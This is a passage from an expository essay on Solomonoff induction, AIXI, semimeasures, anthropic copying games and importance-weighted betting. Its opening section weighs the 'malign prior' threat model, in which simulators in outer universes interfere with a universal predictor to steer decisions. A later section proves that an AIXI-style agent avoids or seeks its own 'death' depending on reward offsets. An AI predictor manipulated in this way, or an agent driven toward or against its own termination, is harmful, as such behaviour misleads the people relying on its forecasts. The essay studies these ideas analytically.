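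Running time does not affect M, but simulators need resources to run their computers. Finding out how people in other universes use M could take enormous resources, which the simulators might prefer to use in their own universe. Different civilisations would also want different decisions, so their efforts might cancel out. Xu replies that one very simple universe could dominate the others, or that a hundred equal rivals could agree that each would have a 1% chance of interfering. Wyeth adds that such bargaining may be hard because the civilisations would have to predict one another, and none of them can compute M.

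On Wyeth's list of requirements, the outer universe must be simple, it must evolve intelligent life, and it must do so fairly early. That life must then have a great deal of computing power and a strong wish to influence worlds it will never see. Each of these five requirements could be met, but someone who gave each an even chance would give all five together only about a 3% chance. That is a loss of only five bits, so the list weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

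Time may be a better defence, because a program loses its weight once it prints something that we observe to be false. Suppose that interfering programs start with 1,000 times the weight of the honest program, and that at each important decision half of those remaining, by weight, print something false. After ten such decisions the two sides are about even, and after twenty the honest program is ahead by about 1,000 to one. Programs that have not yet interfered keep their weight, but they do no harm until they interfere.

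Dai suggests that simulators could avoid this by abandoning each simulation after interfering with it and starting a new one from an untouched copy, so that their combined weight never falls. This can't work forever if some program generates our data, because the log-loss bound then limits M's false alarms, as it did the gruesome machine's. Wyeth reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that moments simple enough to single out become rarer as time passes. But the log-loss bound may be as large as the length of the program for our world, and it treats all bits alike. A predictor could be right about a million trivial bits and wrong about the one that decides a war, and the error would add little to its total log loss.

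Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, which consists entirely of estimates of program lengths that nobody can check. A cautious user could also follow one of Xu's suggestions and use precise historical details to choose the universal machine. Simulators would then have to reproduce that history before they knew which prior they were trying to influence.

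### How foresight gets into the prior

Beings in the outer universe foresee a decision, and M's forecast changes because of it, but this doesn't make the future evidence. The beings predict our data from the laws they think we live under, and no information travels back from the decision. Their prediction is a calculation on a program's work tape, like that of the program that works out the bus company's whole timetable before printing its first bit.

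Updating works the same way for such a program as for any other. As long as a program that interferes and one that doesn't have both printed our record correctly, the ratio of their weights stays the same as the decision approaches. The bit after the decision will change that ratio, but by then people will have acted on the forecast.

The beings' plans influence what their program prints, and so help determine how much probability M gives to each string. This is true whether or not anyone in our world ever uses M, because the choice of universal machine fixes all of M's values.

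## May projected events still guide decisions?

Suppose the commuter has a job interview tomorrow and could take a £10 taxi instead of the bus. Being late would do £40 of damage. After one punctual morning, the three-hypothesis list gives a late bus a probability of 5/14, so the bus has an expected cost of about £14 and the taxi is better. After a second punctual morning, the probability drops to 1/18 and the expected cost to about £2, so the bus is better. In both cases the late bus is only a projection. It can be a good reason to book a taxi, but it doesn't change the weights of the three hypotheses.

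### AIXI

Marcus Hutter combined the universal prior with planning in a theoretical agent called AIXI, which he proposed in 2000. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as working in cycles. In cycle k the agent takes an action a_k, then receives an observation o_k and a reward r_k, which is a number. (In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time.) A hypothesis is now a program q that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. If m is the last cycle, the agent's next action is

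a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

where q runs over the programs for which U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m, and "argmax" means the action that gives the largest result.

For every way events could go from here, the agent multiplies the total future reward by the combined weight of the programs that would produce those events. It adds up the results for each action and picks the action with the highest total, assuming that it will also choose well later. The calculation alternates between maximising and adding because the agent will choose each later action after seeing what has happened by then.

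Past data enter through the last sum. The observations and rewards up to cycle k − 1 are fixed, so any program that printed something else drops out. Future rewards enter through the square brackets, which start at r_k. A past reward therefore counts only as data, and a future reward only as something to gain. (The formula doesn't rescale the surviving weights to add up to 1, but rescaling would change every action's total by the same factor.)

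*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. AIXI is incomputable, but M. Hutter reports that an approximation that predicts using context tree weighting learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules.

### Two buses and two mornings

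The agent can plan around a possible future observation without treating it as data. For example, a commuter with two mornings left in a town can take the ordinary bus, which is worth 6 points, or a new express, which is worth 15 if it is punctual and 0 if it is late. Two programs fit the record so far. The express is always late in the first and always punctual in the second. The first is one bit shorter, so it has weight 2/3 and the second has weight 1/3.

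With only one morning left, the express would be worth 15 × 1/3 = 5 points on average, and the ordinary bus would be better. With two mornings, the commuter can use what they learn on the first to choose a bus on the second.

| Plan | If the express is punctual (1/3) | If it is late (2/3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bus twice | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ordinary bus, then express | 21 | 6 | 11 |
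| Express, then whichever is better | 30 | 6 | 14 |

So the commuter should try the express first, despite thinking it will probably be late. Tomorrow the weight of "punctual" will be either 1 or 0, and its average is still 1/3, as the averaging proof requires. But looking ahead can raise the expected reward, because the commuter will act differently in the two cases.

An intended action is a projected event too. AIXI's programs take actions as input, so they gain no weight by predicting them. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that do predict their own actions. Suppose two copies of such an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent reasons that if it cooperates, its copy probably will too, so it cooperates. It compares what it would expect after each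 possible action, but it doesn't count these forecasts as data either. Of the possible actions, only the one it takes goes into the record.

### Is the missing probability the agent's death?

AIXI's prior is made of semimeasures, so it gives some probability to programs that print nothing more. Campbell's *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability* defends taking this literally for prediction. If a black box that stamps 0s and 1s on a tape might stop for good, a forecaster needs probabilities for a 0, for a 1, and for no further symbol. The third is the amount by which the first two fall short of one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* extends the idea to agents. An agent that receives no further observations can take no further actions, which the paper equates with death.

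It proves that an agent of this kind behaves as if death were a state with a reward of 0 forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change such an agent's choices, but subtracting 1 here makes death the best outcome, so the agent seeks it.

The agent's own survival also misleads it. Suppose an action carries a 50% risk of death, and a rival hypothesis describes the same world without the risk. Each time the agent takes the action and survives, the odds of the safe hypothesis double. Only the agent's death could count against that hypothesis, and the agent will never observe it. If the safe hypothesis starts at one in a million, it reaches even odds after about twenty survivals. The agent is applying Bayes' rule correctly, since only about one agent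 in a million would survive that long in the dangerous world. But the few that do will badly underestimate the risk of the next attempt. An agent that never takes the risky action learns nothing about it, so it may keep believing, for example, that jumping off a cliff would kill it.

The proof about the death state seems to support Sterkenburg's objection that bits could encode an ending too. The proof adds a "death" observation that repeats forever, which turns the semimeasure into an ordinary probability distribution. A hypothesis can therefore include death without using the missing probability to represent it.

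Wyeth makes a further objection in *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, an informal companion to his paper with Hutter. Programs tend to stop after strings with short descriptions, and most such strings have nothing to do with destruction. AIXI could also expect its machine to be smashed without expecting the sequence to end. It might predict blank input from broken sensors and actions that no longer have any effect.

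If the missing probability instead represents ignorance, the agent needs a rule for acting under ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter examine a pessimistic rule, the Choquet integral, which assigns the missing probability to possible continuations in whichever way is worst for the agent. When 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation gives no reward, so the result is the same as when the missing probability is treated as the chance of death. Otherwise the two results can differ.

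One of their examples has two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the sequence ends before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on. Always taking action 1 is then worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The value of always taking action 2 depends on how we treat the missing probability.

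| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always taking action 2 |
|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the lowest possible reward of 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaled away, so the sequence never ends | 2 |

The agent should prefer action 1 in the first row and action 2 in the other two. The forecasts come from the same semimeasure in every row, so the preferred action changes because of how the agent uses them. If the designer knows that action 2 might destroy the machine, it seems safer to include that risk explicitly in the hypotheses and rewards than to hope the missing probability will represent it.

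The pessimistic rule has a mathematical advantage because, under suitable conditions, a program can approximate its values from below. This isn't always possible if we assign other values to histories that end. But that advantage is no reason to expect the worst, and Wyeth says he sees no obvious philosophical reason for pessimism. A reader replied that an agent can't steer outcomes it is ignorant of, so they will probably be worse than the ones it can steer. This supports some pessimism but not the assumption that the worst will happen.

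Wyeth and Hutter also let the agent have preferences over whole histories instead of adding up rewards. They have to exclude some preferences, because these can make an agent that looks ahead never act. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Pressing one step later is always worth slightly more, so there is no best time to press, and an agent that keeps waiting gets nothing.

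### The copying game

Steiner's *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* describes a game in which a Solomonoff reasoner appears to lose chocolate by looking ahead. A superhuman experimenter tosses a coin and, depending on the result, either leaves you alone or makes one copy of you. You don't know which happened. Specifying either the original or the copy takes an extra bit, so you assign a probability of 1/2 to being uncopied and 1/4 to being each of the two. The experimenter will later shoot one of the two.

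Before the shooting, you accept two deals. The first gains you an average of 0.05 bars of chocolate (1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1.9), and the second 0.125 (1/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 0.5). After the shooting only one of the pair is left, so Steiner assumes the extra bit is no longer needed and the probabilities are now 1/2 and 1/2. A third deal then also looks worth 0.05 bars.

| | Uncopied | Copied, survives | Copied, dies |
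|---|---|---|---|
| First deal | +2 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Second deal | 0 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Third deal | −2 | +2.1 | – |
| Total | 0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

The uncopied person breaks even and both of the others lose.

A commenter found the mistake in the step that set the weights to 1/2 and 1/2. Each hypothesis covers your whole history of experience, and surviving is an observation like any other. It eliminates the hypothesis that you are the one who dies and leaves the 2 to 1 ratio between the others unchanged, so the weights become 2/3 and 1/3. With these weights, the third deal would lose you about 0.63 bars on average, so you refuse it.

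Steiner replied that a locator might pick you out by a property. If that property is being alive and having your history, it matches two people before the shooting and one afterwards, so the locator needs no extra bit after the shooting. Another commenter answered that the dead copy still exists in spacetime. To exclude it, the locator has to specify someone who is alive after time t and trace that person's history back to the start. Specifying t takes about K(t) bits, which multiplies the weight by about 2^(−K(t)).

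That penalty may be small if everyone knows in advance who will survive, as in the case Steiner raised, where the experimenter has announced that copy number 0 will live. But then "copy number 0" was already a short description before the shooting, so the survivor had the extra weight all along.

No fixed set of weights would make you accept all three deals. The third is attractive only if the survivor has at least 0.95 times the weight of the uncopied person. The second is attractive only if the copy who dies has at least half the survivor's weight, so together the two copies must have at least 1.42 times the uncopied person's weight. But the first is attractive only if they have less than 1.06 times that weight. This is true for any choice of locators. For example, a reasoner whose locators are coordinates gives each of the three people the same weight and refuses the first deal. So only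 someone whose weights change for a reason other than an observation would accept all three.

Another commenter thought the game was unfair because Solomonoff induction makes predictions and doesn't determine how much to care about copies. The commenter added that AIXI wouldn't behave like that.

### Betting by importance

When betting, Matolcsi advises multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by how much the decision would matter to us if that hypothesis were true. In the story of the oracle and the alien war, people asked only for a probability and lost their planets. The war matters far more in an unsimulated world, where large parts of the universe depend on it, than in a simulation that takes little compute and may end next week.

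Matolcsi applies the rule to a personal case. Matolcsi accepts much of the simulation argument and thinks there is a decent chance of being in a brief simulation that will end once the essay is finished, perhaps with a thank-you message in the sky. But Matolcsi would refuse a $100 bet that the message will appear, because the winnings would be worthless if the simulation were about to end.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of the message is 90% and a dollar does a hundredth as much good in the simulation as outside it. An even $100 bet on the message gains $80 on average. If you weight each dollar by the good it does, the bet gains 0.9 × $1 and loses 0.1 × $100, an average loss of $9.10. You would bet as if the message had a probability of only about 8%.

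Matolcsi's conclusion that only expected values are real and that probabilities are "cursed" seems to go too far. The 8% applies only to stakes that lose their value in the simulation. A bar of chocolate that you eat at once might be just as good there, and the right figure for a bet with that prize is still 90%. We need the underlying probability to work out the odds for each new kind of stake. In AIXI's formula, importance belongs in the square brackets with the rewards, separate from the weights of the programs.

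The same rule can reverse the practical conclusion of the doomsday argument without refuting the argument. Suppose the argument has raised your probability for the short future, with 200 billion people in total, from 10% to 99%. A project that would help everyone still to be born would reach about 91 billion people in that future and nearly 200 trillion in the long one, or 2,200 times as many. If you care equally about each of them, the long future should count about twenty times as much in your decision, even though you give it a probability of only 1%.

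This also shows a danger in the rule. If there is no limit to how much a decision can matter, very unlikely hypotheses can outweigh likely ones. A hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion but a trillion times the usual stakes would count about a thousand times as much as a near certainty with the usual stakes.

The rule is also demanding, because it works best for someone who cares impartially about everyone affected. Matolcsi admits to having no good answer for selfish people, and thinks that caring about "this me" but not about identical copies may be incoherent. A milder selfishness, where you care more about beings the more they resemble you, avoids this problem. Matolcsi regrets that warmer kinds of partial concern also seem somewhat incoherent.

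Counting copies doesn't work in an infinite universe, so both the probabilities and the stakes need some other weighting, such as one based on the length of each moment's description. A friend of Matolcsi's who accepts this weighting remarked that creating the hottest object in the known universe must have greatly benefited our souls, because it made us easier to point to. Matolcsi finds the idea "very wacky", but thinks some weighting is necessary and has no better one.
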